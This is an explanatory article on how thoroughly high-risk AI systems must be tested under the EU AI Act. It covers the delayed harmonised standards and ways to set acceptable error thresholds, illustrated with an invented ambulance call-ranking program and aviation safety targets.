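# How thoroughly high-risk AI systems should be tested before use, and who should decide

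## What the EU AI Act requires before a high-risk system is sold or used

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, and imposes lighter duties on others, such as a requirement to label synthetic images. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems, which lawmakers considered useful enough to allow but capable of serious harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Once these rules apply, developers will have to test such systems before selling or using them.

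The Act requires developers to test against thresholds fixed in advance and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify an error rate, a minimum number of test cases or a level of statistical confidence. Someone has to set those figures for every system. Together they make up the required level, meaning how safe, accurate and robust the developer must show the system to be, and how strong the proof must be. Setting the level too low exposes people to harm that better testing would have prevented, while setting it too high means useful systems arrive late, or only from companies that can afford the tests.

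### Providers and deployers

The provider must do the testing. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, Article 3 defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

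Suppose a software company writes a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a public ambulance service buys it for its control room. The company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer. If the service had instead commissioned the program and run it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

Almost every testing duty refers to the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies. A provider who specifies "emergency medical calls in French" has less to test than one who specifies all emergency calls in any language. Sales material counts as part of the specification, along with the manual and the technical documentation, so a provider can't reduce its testing by describing a narrow use in the manual while advertising the system for broader use.

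### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out both routes. The first is based on existing EU product safety laws. *Annex I* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these laws, which include those on toys, lifts, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (laboratory tests on samples such as blood). An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the laws require an outside body to assess that product before sale. Software that looks for tumours on medical scans is a typical example, because it is itself a medical device.

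The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July 2026 what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify. For example, a program that stops a lift cabin when it senses a fault is a safety component, but one that shortens waiting times normally isn't, unless a malfunction could hurt someone.

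A system can also be high-risk because of its use, even if no regulated product is involved. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists such uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. They include filtering job applications, scoring individuals' credit, marking students' work and helping officials examine asylum claims. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching police, fire and medical services, so the invented ambulance program is high-risk.

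A system can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of software that spots life-threatening calls waiting in a queue, which is high-risk even though a human call-taker decides what to do about the alert. Software that only transcribes a caller's words and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d), since it does not evaluate or classify the call. But the Commission's high-risk examples include software that does both and also compares the call with earlier ones to help the call-taker judge severity.

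Providers can't yet rely too heavily on such examples. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May, as a text for comment.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, namely those that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of system:

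- systems for a narrow procedural task
- systems that improve the result of work a person has already finished
- systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- systems that only prepare the ground for an assessment

The European Commission gives the example of software that translates applications for public benefits. Translation is a necessary step, but it does not decide who is eligible. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, can never use the exemption.

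The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to any authority that asks for it. The ambulance program does not seem to qualify for the exemption, because it influences the order in which ambulances leave.

### Cars, aircraft, trains and machinery

The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Section B contains the transport laws. Laura Pliauskaite of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists seven, covering aviation, road and farm vehicles, and rail. These sectors already had their own approval procedures and authorities, and lawmakers chose not to interfere with them. Under Article 2(2), the testing duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15 therefore do not bind the maker of an AI-based braking system for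 cars. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules under the sector laws. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) of the Digital Omnibus state that the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", without a general deadline.

The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under Section A, the maker of a robot arm with an AI-based collision sensor faced both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on testing, and keep a consistent level of protection. At least on paper, the change therefore simplifies the rules for machinery makers more than it relaxes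 them.

The Commission can also limit a particular requirement in Articles 9 to 15 for products that stayed in Section A, where a product law already protects people at least as well as that requirement does. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Until it does, a maker of medical devices can't be sure which of the Act's testing duties will apply in full.

### When the rules start, and what happens to older systems

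The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Union postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards meant to help providers comply and in setting up the national authorities meant to supervise providers. Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus, which contains the postponement, on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

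The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the provider first sold or supplied that type and model, not when it makes each sale. If the ambulance program first goes on sale in October 2027, the company could still sell the same version to new control rooms in 2029 without having tested it as the Act requires.

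That freedom ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, such as the ambulance program, but has no end date for systems intended for private firms. A tool for filtering job applications could stay on sale as long as its design stays essentially the same, which gives providers a reason to release a first version before the deadline.

Few AI products go unchanged for years, though, so the meaning of "significant change" matters a great deal. A recital of the original Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change which the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and which affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, which may never have gone through such an assessment.

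### The provisions on testing

Article 9 obliges providers to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The provider must identify what could go wrong, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and take measures against it. Article 9(5) requires that the risk that remains, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The clause sets no scale for that judgement and does not specify who makes it. In practice the provider judges first, and for most Annex III uses no outside body has to approve the result before release.

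Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and finally inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. For the ambulance program, this might mean improving the ranking, then sending uncertain calls to a human, then warning control rooms about the kinds of call the program handles badly. Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so they do not cover a shortage of ambulances.

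The terms "technically feasible" and "acceptable" in Article 9(5) are in some tension. "Technically feasible" on its own suggests that a provider must reduce risk as far as the technology allows, whatever the cost, while "acceptable" suggests that it may stop at some point. The text provides no formula for reconciling them.

Under Article 9(6), providers must test high-risk systems to find the right protective measures and to make sure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and meet the Act's other requirements. Article 9(7) permits tests in real-world conditions, subject to separate rules. Article 9(8) requires providers to test before release and, as appropriate, during development, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

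For the ambulance program, a metric could be the share of life-threatening calls that the program ranks too low, and the threshold would be a ceiling on that share. If the provider writes the ceiling down as a test condition before testing starts, it becomes an acceptance criterion. The word "prior" stops a provider from running the test first and then choosing a pass mark that the result meets. "Probabilistic" implies that some failures will occur. But the wording allows a ceiling of one call in fifty or one in five thousand, and a test on a hundred calls or a hundred thousand.

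Article 10 governs the data, including testing data, which the Act defines as data used in an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as expected before release. Testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people concerned and reflect the setting in which deployers will use the system. A test set for the ambulance program would need calls from children, people with regional accents, people who speak the language poorly, and people on noisy streets, to the extent that the control room receives such calls. Providers must also check the data for biases and gaps.

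These requirements for testing data apply even to a system built from hand-written rules, which has no training data. On quantity, Article 10 only requires providers to assess the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the data they need. Providers decide how many cases a test needs and how many should come from each group.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness (resilience against errors and faults) and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups.

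A declaration helps an ambulance service compare two products, but it does not set a minimum standard. A provider that honestly declares a poor result has met the duty to declare. Whether the result is good enough depends on what "appropriate" means. Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring this. It sets no deadline and does not require anyone to use them.

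### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave open

The Act reasonably ties the required level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose instead of setting one error rate for all high-risk systems. The same articles cover lifts, exam marking and border control, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be unacceptable in another. Under this approach, several decisions that look technical are about who bears which risk.

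The choice of metric is one of them. If one emergency call in a hundred were life-threatening, a program that missed every such call would still classify 99% of calls correctly. Overall accuracy is plainly the wrong measure here, but Article 15 does not explicitly rule it out. If a provider counts missed emergencies instead, it faces a trade-off. Marking more calls as urgent reduces the number missed, but it also sends ambulances to minor injuries while other patients wait. A provider cannot determine from the test data how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cardiac arrest. The requirement that accuracy be "appropriate" also leaves open whether the program must match experienced call-takers, beat them, or only improve on an understaffed control room.

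The phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" somewhat narrows what the Act requires. Article 8 requires providers to take it into account, and the recital on accuracy, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also links it to the expected level of performance. The Act does not define the phrase, but "generally acknowledged" points to what competent practitioners accept, which is probably less than the best result any laboratory has achieved. Comparing a system with accepted practice can set the standard too low or too high. If every call-ranking program on the market misses too many heart attacks, matching the others does not make the risk acceptable. If they all perform far better than patients' safety demands, a cheaper and slightly weaker program might still do more good than none. A new kind of use may have no acknowledged practice to compare with, and the first provider's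 own figure could then become the benchmark for later providers.

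## Who fixes the required level today

In EU product law, lawmakers normally state an aim using words like "appropriate", and expert committees then write technical standards that describe how engineers can meet it. For high-risk AI, the task passes from the Act to the European Commission, then to a committee run by two standards bodies, back to the Commission for approval, and finally to the provider. A maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases could be set at any of these stages, but so far no one has set either before the task reaches the provider.

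### From the Act to a harmonised standard

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for the proposed law. Their members are national standards organisations from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

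In June 2025 the European Commission replaced its standardisation request with one that matched the Act's final text. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. It defines "state of the art" as technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. This need not include the latest experimental research.

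Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission representatives attend meetings to keep the work in line with the Act but do not draft the standards. When a draft is ready, national standards bodies invite public comments and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. A second vote, called the formal vote, normally follows.

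The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a harmonised standard and creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. If the company behind the ambulance program follows a cited standard on risk management, an authority could still find that the program breaches Article 9, but it would have to show why. Without the standard, the company would have to show that the program complies.

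The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard must therefore contain an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

The Commission has some influence over a standard's content because it can refuse to cite a weak one. But it judges the standard against the Act and its own request. Neither contains an error rate, so it would have little basis for insisting on one at that stage.

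### Why standards stay voluntary

Providers may ignore a harmonised standard, because their legal duties come from the Act itself. The ambulance company could show in its own way that it meets Articles 9 and 15, but it would lose the presumption of conformity. Keeping standards voluntary prevents unelected standards bodies from making binding law and lets providers use better methods than the committee's.

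For some products, the choice is more limited. Certain product laws, including the EU's toy safety rules, let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside body if they have applied harmonised standards. For high-risk AI products, Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The EU kept this condition when it reworded Article 43(3) in the Digital Omnibus. The only standard cited so far deals with quality management, so no manufacturer could yet meet the condition.

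### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts directly. Article 41 allows them only if the Commission has requested a standard and one of four things has happened:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- the standards do not comply with the request
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights

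Also, the Official Journal must not already cite a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

Common specifications also create a presumption of conformity, but they put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications or the overlapping parts.

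In the case of accuracy, the missed deadlines described below satisfy the first part of the test. The second part is debatable because JTC 21 is working on a standard and the Act does not say how long a reasonable period is. When the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, it listed delays in making common specifications available among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It also urged the Commission to have support for providers in place "in due time". Article 41 does not prevent the Commission from including numbers in common specifications, so it could probably limit how many emergencies call-ranking software may miss.

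### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The original request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one of 31 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The second deadline was hardly realistic. The Commission set it on 23 June, less than ten weeks in advance, although CEN-CENELEC had said in April that the work would probably finish in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025).

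The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had described some of the causes in 2024. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues, reported that experts often struggled to agree on which new standards to start and what each should cover. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because many of them deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is concerned with risks to other people. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants might cost an employer little but seriously harm the applicants.

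In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a faster procedure, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the main measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the boards had also postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

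The drawback of skipping the formal vote is that JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. A standard can come out without a necessary threshold, even if someone pointed out the gap, as long as the enquiry vote is positive. Critics have also questioned how open the process is, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) brought that dispute back to the Commission in November.

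### Where the standards stand

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. These are the standards that bear most directly on testing, with the latest recorded stage of each:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets (Article 10) | In development |
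| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy (Article 15) | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness (Article 15) | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. It was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard describes how providers should set up and maintain a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company controls its own work. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system to include written procedures for testing before, during and after development. The standard changes rather little about the required level, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". A company can follow its test procedures exactly and still choose a pass mark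 that is far too low.

JTC 21 first handled accuracy and robustness together in a draft numbered prEN 18229-2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a project record from the Serbian standards body, shows that a comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed only logging, transparency and human oversight as parts of the 18229 series. In its *AI trustworthiness framework* series, DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for separate projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). The number prEN 18229-2 is now used for the transparency standard, so older articles that call it the accuracy standard are out of date.

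JTC 21 may have kept its earlier text when it registered a new project, but the timetable is still tight. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the two projects began. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or renew it if it wants a harmonised standard on accuracy.

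### A risk standard without a risk level

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, leaves the provider to define "acceptable". It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The wording closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also leaves the level to the manufacturer.

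The draft does regulate how providers arrive at their criteria. It sets out one process for each individual risk that remains after protective measures (residual risk) and another for the system's overall residual risk. It lists the policy for establishing the criteria under "management responsibilities", so the company's leadership is responsible for it. Two informative annexes offer guidance but impose no requirements, one on interference with fundamental rights and the other on the evidence behind a provider's criteria.

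In the ambulance example, the company's managers would therefore decide how many life-threatening calls the program may rank too low. They would need to use an objective criterion and document how they reached the figure, but two companies could follow the same process and set very different limits. If the Commission cites the standard, both might benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought one limit too high could still challenge it, but could not point to a figure in the standard.

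The clause on testing takes up about three of the draft's roughly seventy pages. It covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of what the tests should achieve, with the means and schedule for achieving it. The plan must be in writing and kept in the risk management file, which holds the provider's records on risk. An inspector can then compare the plan with the tests the provider ran. Monitoring is meant to keep testing in line with the plan as the work proceeds.

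The definition of a test report is looser. A "test completion report" summarises the testing, and a note adds that it "may contain statistical analysis". In a standard, "may" means that the analysis is allowed but not required, as it would be if the note said "shall". A report that the ambulance program ranked 98% of urgent calls correctly would therefore fit the definition without discussing how much chance could have affected the result. This is a serious weakness if nothing else in the standards requires that analysis, because 98% of fifty calls is much weaker evidence than 98% of five thousand.

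### What a standard on accuracy could settle

The Commission's request gives JTC 21 some freedom here. It asks for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but also says that providers should "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels. "Where justified", the standards should also include metrics for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". The request uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean the ability to perform the task the system was designed for, so the share of correct answers is only one possible measure.

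Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote that it "may not be possible" for standards to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They wanted standards to set general requirements that would make providers justify their choice of metrics and thresholds. The standards should state what providers must consider when choosing between metrics, how to measure accuracy reliably, and what evidence to document and in how much detail.

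Requirements of this kind could still rule out a lot of poor testing. The ambulance company would choose its own ceiling, but a standard could require it to count missed emergencies separately from other errors, derive the ceiling from the criteria in its risk management file, and report results for children or callers with strong accents.

A standard could set some numbers for every sector, because the calculation that links a permitted failure probability to a number of test cases is the same for lifts as for exam marking. It could require providers to report an upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. It could set that level at 95% and require the bound to fall below the provider's own ceiling. JTC 21 might prefer stricter confidence levels where failures can kill, but even a short table of levels would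 constrain providers.

A common ceiling on errors is much harder to justify because the consequences differ so much between uses. With an exam mark or an asylum claim, people may not even agree on what counts as an error. Yet standards that cover many industries sometimes include failure rates. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability, each with a numerical range, and requires users to choose a level based on the risk. JTC 21 could try something similar for AI, with stricter ranges for more severe harms. This would probably suit physical injuries better than violations of fundamental rights, for which no comparable scale of severity exists.

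More specialised standards are being developed, but most group systems by technology. JTC 21, for example, is drafting evaluation methods for computer vision, and an international committee is doing the same for language processing. Providers can use such standards to measure errors in image recognition. The standards are less suited to setting an acceptable number of errors, because the same technique may be used to look for tumours in one product and to check passports in another.

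Standards for particular sectors could settle that more easily, and the Commission's request allows them. But the accuracy project does not appear to be sector-specific. Its abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector".

The Digital Omnibus could also lead to standards that set required levels, but only for some systems. It requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. A standard for AI in medical devices, for example, could then include thresholds for particular diagnoses. The Commission's duty does not cover systems that are high-risk only because Annex III lists their use. The ambulance program is one of these, so its provider will probably have to choose its own ceiling even if the accuracy standard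 arrives before December 2027.

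## Choosing how much risk is acceptable

A provider that has to set its own limit on errors can work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent to a test condition. It defines a failure, grades the harm that a failure can cause, and estimates how often the relevant cases occur. It then chooses a tolerable rate of harm and calculates the failure probability that keeps harm below that rate. Most of this is evidence and arithmetic, but the tolerable rate is a value judgement, which regulators of aircraft, machinery, vehicles and medical devices have made in quite different ways.

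### From deaths to a pass mark

The company behind the ambulance program might proceed as follows. All the figures are invented and keep the arithmetic simple.

The program sorts calls into four categories, with the top one reserved for life-threatening emergencies. The company defines a failure as a life-threatening call that the program puts in any lower category. This definition still needs more detail. Doctors will have to decide afterwards which calls were life-threatening, because callers sometimes describe a heart attack as indigestion. The company must also decide whether a mistake still counts as a failure if the program corrects it after twenty seconds. A crash that leaves calls unsorted is a different kind of failure and needs its own limit.

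A wrongly downgraded call can lead to death, lasting injury, or just an anxious wait. The company could set a limit for each outcome, but here it counts only avoidable deaths, meaning those a prompt ambulance would have prevented. It estimates that one in ten wrongly downgraded life-threatening calls leads to an avoidable death.

The service takes 500,000 calls a year, of which 5,000 are life-threatening. If p is the failure probability, the chance that the program downgrades any one of those 5,000 calls, then:

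avoidable deaths a year = 5,000 × p × 0.1 = 500p

The managers decide to accept at most 0.5 avoidable deaths a year from this kind of failure, or one every two years. So 500p can be at most 0.5, and p can be at most 0.001. The program can downgrade at most one life-threatening call in a thousand, which is five a year.

The company can now set its acceptance criterion, which is that the 95% upper confidence bound on p must not exceed 0.001 for life-threatening calls like those the service receives. The criterion uses a confidence bound because a program could pass a short test by luck.

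The one-in-ten figure is probably the least reliable. The company can't run an experiment that delays ambulances, so it has to study past cases, and doctors will disagree about which patients a faster response would have saved. If the true figure is one in five, p must be at most 0.0005, but if it is one in twenty, p can be as high as 0.002. A cautious company would use the higher estimate of harm.

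The company must also decide whether the limit of 0.5 deaths a year applies to each service or to the product as a whole. If it sells the program to twenty services of the same size, a p of 0.001 means ten deaths a year in total. Keeping the total to 0.5 would require a p of 0.00005. Aviation and road regulators mostly avoid this problem by stating rates per hour of use. This is convenient for manufacturers, but it means a widely used product can kill more people than a rarely used one without exceeding its limit.

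The same limit can also sound strict or lax depending on how the company presents it. A limit of half a death a year equals one death per million calls, or one per 10,000 life-threatening calls. The second figure is more informative, because only those callers are exposed to this failure.

There is reason to be cautious about relying on call-takers to catch the program's errors. If they caught half, the program could miss two calls in a thousand and cause no more deaths. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2024, lets aircraft manufacturers assume that a crew will respond correctly to a failure if the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable. But the FAA considers it infeasible at present to assign a probability to crew errors. The ambulance program gives no warning when it ranks a call too low, so a busy call-taker may have nothing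 to respond to.

### Five rules for the tolerable rate

The managers chose 0.5 deaths by judgement. Several rules can constrain that judgement, but they can give very different answers once the company considers how well the control room works without the program.

Suppose dispatchers working alone already downgrade 2% of life-threatening calls. That is 100 calls and ten avoidable deaths a year. The rules would then allow the following:

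| Rule | Highest p allowed | Avoidable deaths a year from missed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 0.5 deaths | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on the cost of improvement | Varies |
| At least as good as the existing system | 0.02 | 10 |
| Better than a human, here by half | 0.01 | 5 |
| Benefit weighed against risk, if faster dispatch saves three other lives a year | 0.026 | 13, less the three saved |

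**A fixed ceiling** is the easiest rule to test against. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long held that an industrial activity should normally expose a member of the public to no more than a one in 10,000 risk of death per year.

The main objection to a ceiling is that it doesn't take into account how many people would die without the program. A program with a p of 0.005 would cause 2.5 deaths a year, while the dispatchers' errors cause ten. The ceiling would prohibit the program, and 7.5 more people would die each year than if it were used. A ceiling can also be too lenient. If the dispatchers missed only one call in 2,000, a program that just met the 0.001 limit would double the number of deaths.

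Defenders of a ceiling can reply that it protects everyone equally and doesn't depend on the provider's account of how bad things were before. A service that misses 2% of its emergencies could also train its dispatchers or hire more. This reply is weaker if the service has measured its own errors well, but otherwise a ceiling may be the only limit anyone can check.

**As low as reasonably practicable** is a British legal principle. Since a court case in 1949, it has required employers to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. If a week's extra work would cut the program's p from 0.001 to 0.0005, the company would have to do it, even though 0.001 already met its ceiling.

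This rule gives no number in advance, but Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to set thresholds before they test. It also relies on cost estimates from the company that would have to pay. One solution is to combine the rule with a cap, as aviation regulators do for latent failures, which are faults that nobody notices until a second fault makes them dangerous. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specifications for large aeroplanes, requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures "as far as practical" and otherwise minimise the time they go unnoticed. Where one latent fault and one further failure could together destroy the aircraft, the combined probability of the latent faults must be no more than one in 1,000.

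The FAA uses the same figure more flexibly when it judges whether a manufacturer has minimised latent failures in general. It accepts a figure above one in 1,000 if meeting the limit would require complex maintenance on the flight line, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes. A rigid limit could then make the aircraft less safe.

French railway engineers popularized the rule that a new system must be **at least as good as the existing system**. The European Commission included a version of it in Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, which requires manufacturers to show that their vehicles are free of unreasonable risk "when compared with comparable transport services and situations".

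This rule can preserve a bad situation and hide which people are harmed. A program with a p of 0.02 would match the dispatchers overall, but all 100 of its misses might be among 500 callers who speak the local language poorly. One in five of them would then get a slow ambulance. The company can fix this by applying the rule to each group of callers separately. To keep the rule from preserving a bad situation, regulators can tighten the standard as products improve. The Commission's JRC suggests in its guidance on the vehicle regulation that raising the acceptance criteria over time may be good practice.

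The existing system is hard to measure. The JRC notes that crash data are difficult to break down to match the conditions in which a particular automated vehicle will drive, and that databases differ in how they record severity. Ambulance services have a similar problem because many dispatch errors are found only when someone compares the call with the hospital's records.

"Better than a human" is an unclear standard unless it specifies which human. A dispatcher at the end of a night shift is easier to outperform than a rested one with twenty years' experience. The vehicle regulation partly addresses this by using "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" as the comparison, which excludes drunk and reckless drivers.

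A more serious objection is that software errors are less independent than human ones. An update that made the program misread a common description of a stroke would affect every control room using it on the same day, while dispatchers' mistakes are more scattered. This is a good reason to require the program to outperform dispatchers by some margin. Public opinion may be another reason, since the JRC says manufacturers may take into account that society tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than ordinary crashes. Because the program assists people, the fairest comparison is between a control room that uses it and one that does not.

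**Weighing benefit against risk** is the usual approach for medical devices. EU law accepts a device's risks if the benefits to the patient outweigh them, so a heart valve can be acceptable even though the operation to implant it kills some patients. As the table shows, this rule could allow a program that misses more emergencies than the dispatchers do, if it saves enough lives elsewhere.

The provider has an interest in overstating the benefits, but a regulator can counter this by demanding evidence as strong for the benefits as for the risks. Depending on the use, the people who benefit may also not be the people at risk. Anyone who calls an ambulance might gain or lose from the program, but when an employer uses software to filter applications, the employer saves time and the applicants are harmed by the errors. Article 9 of the AI Act also has no explicit benefit-risk test, so an Annex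 III provider that relied on this rule would have a weaker legal basis than a device manufacturer.

A sensible policy for the ambulance program would be to require that it do no worse than the dispatchers for any group of callers, and then to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The company keeps the figure of 0.001 because it is far below the dispatchers' 2% and development tests suggest that the program can reach it. If the dispatchers were much better, the company would need a stricter figure.

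### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has the best-known number: a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It belongs to a scale on which worse failures must be rarer. EASA and the FAA use almost the same one:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
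| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

EASA explains where the last figure came from. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of these. Regulators thought new designs should do no worse, so they set a target of one serious accident caused by systems per ten million flight hours. But they could only have checked this target by analysing all of an aircraft's systems together. So they assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of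 one occurrence per billion flight hours.

The number therefore began as an "at least as good as before" rule and became a fixed limit. It applies separately to each way the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, so the risk for the whole aircraft may be about a hundred times higher. If the ambulance company wanted its limit of 0.5 deaths to cover crashes and lost calls as well as wrong rankings, it would likewise have to divide the 0.5 among them, and p would have to fall.

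The binding requirement is that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", with no number attached. The numbers are in guidance, and manufacturers may show compliance by other means. The FAA calls its values guidelines and treats a result up to three times too high as still "on the order of" one in a billion. Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. The FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient because its inputs are too uncertain. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule published in August 2024, standardised the criteria for these assessments across large aeroplanes' systems.

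A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test by flying, so manufacturers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the failure rates of individual parts. They support the calculation with tests on the ground, in simulators and in flight. For example, if two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This only works if the failures are independent, so regulators pay close attention to anything that could make several parts fail together.

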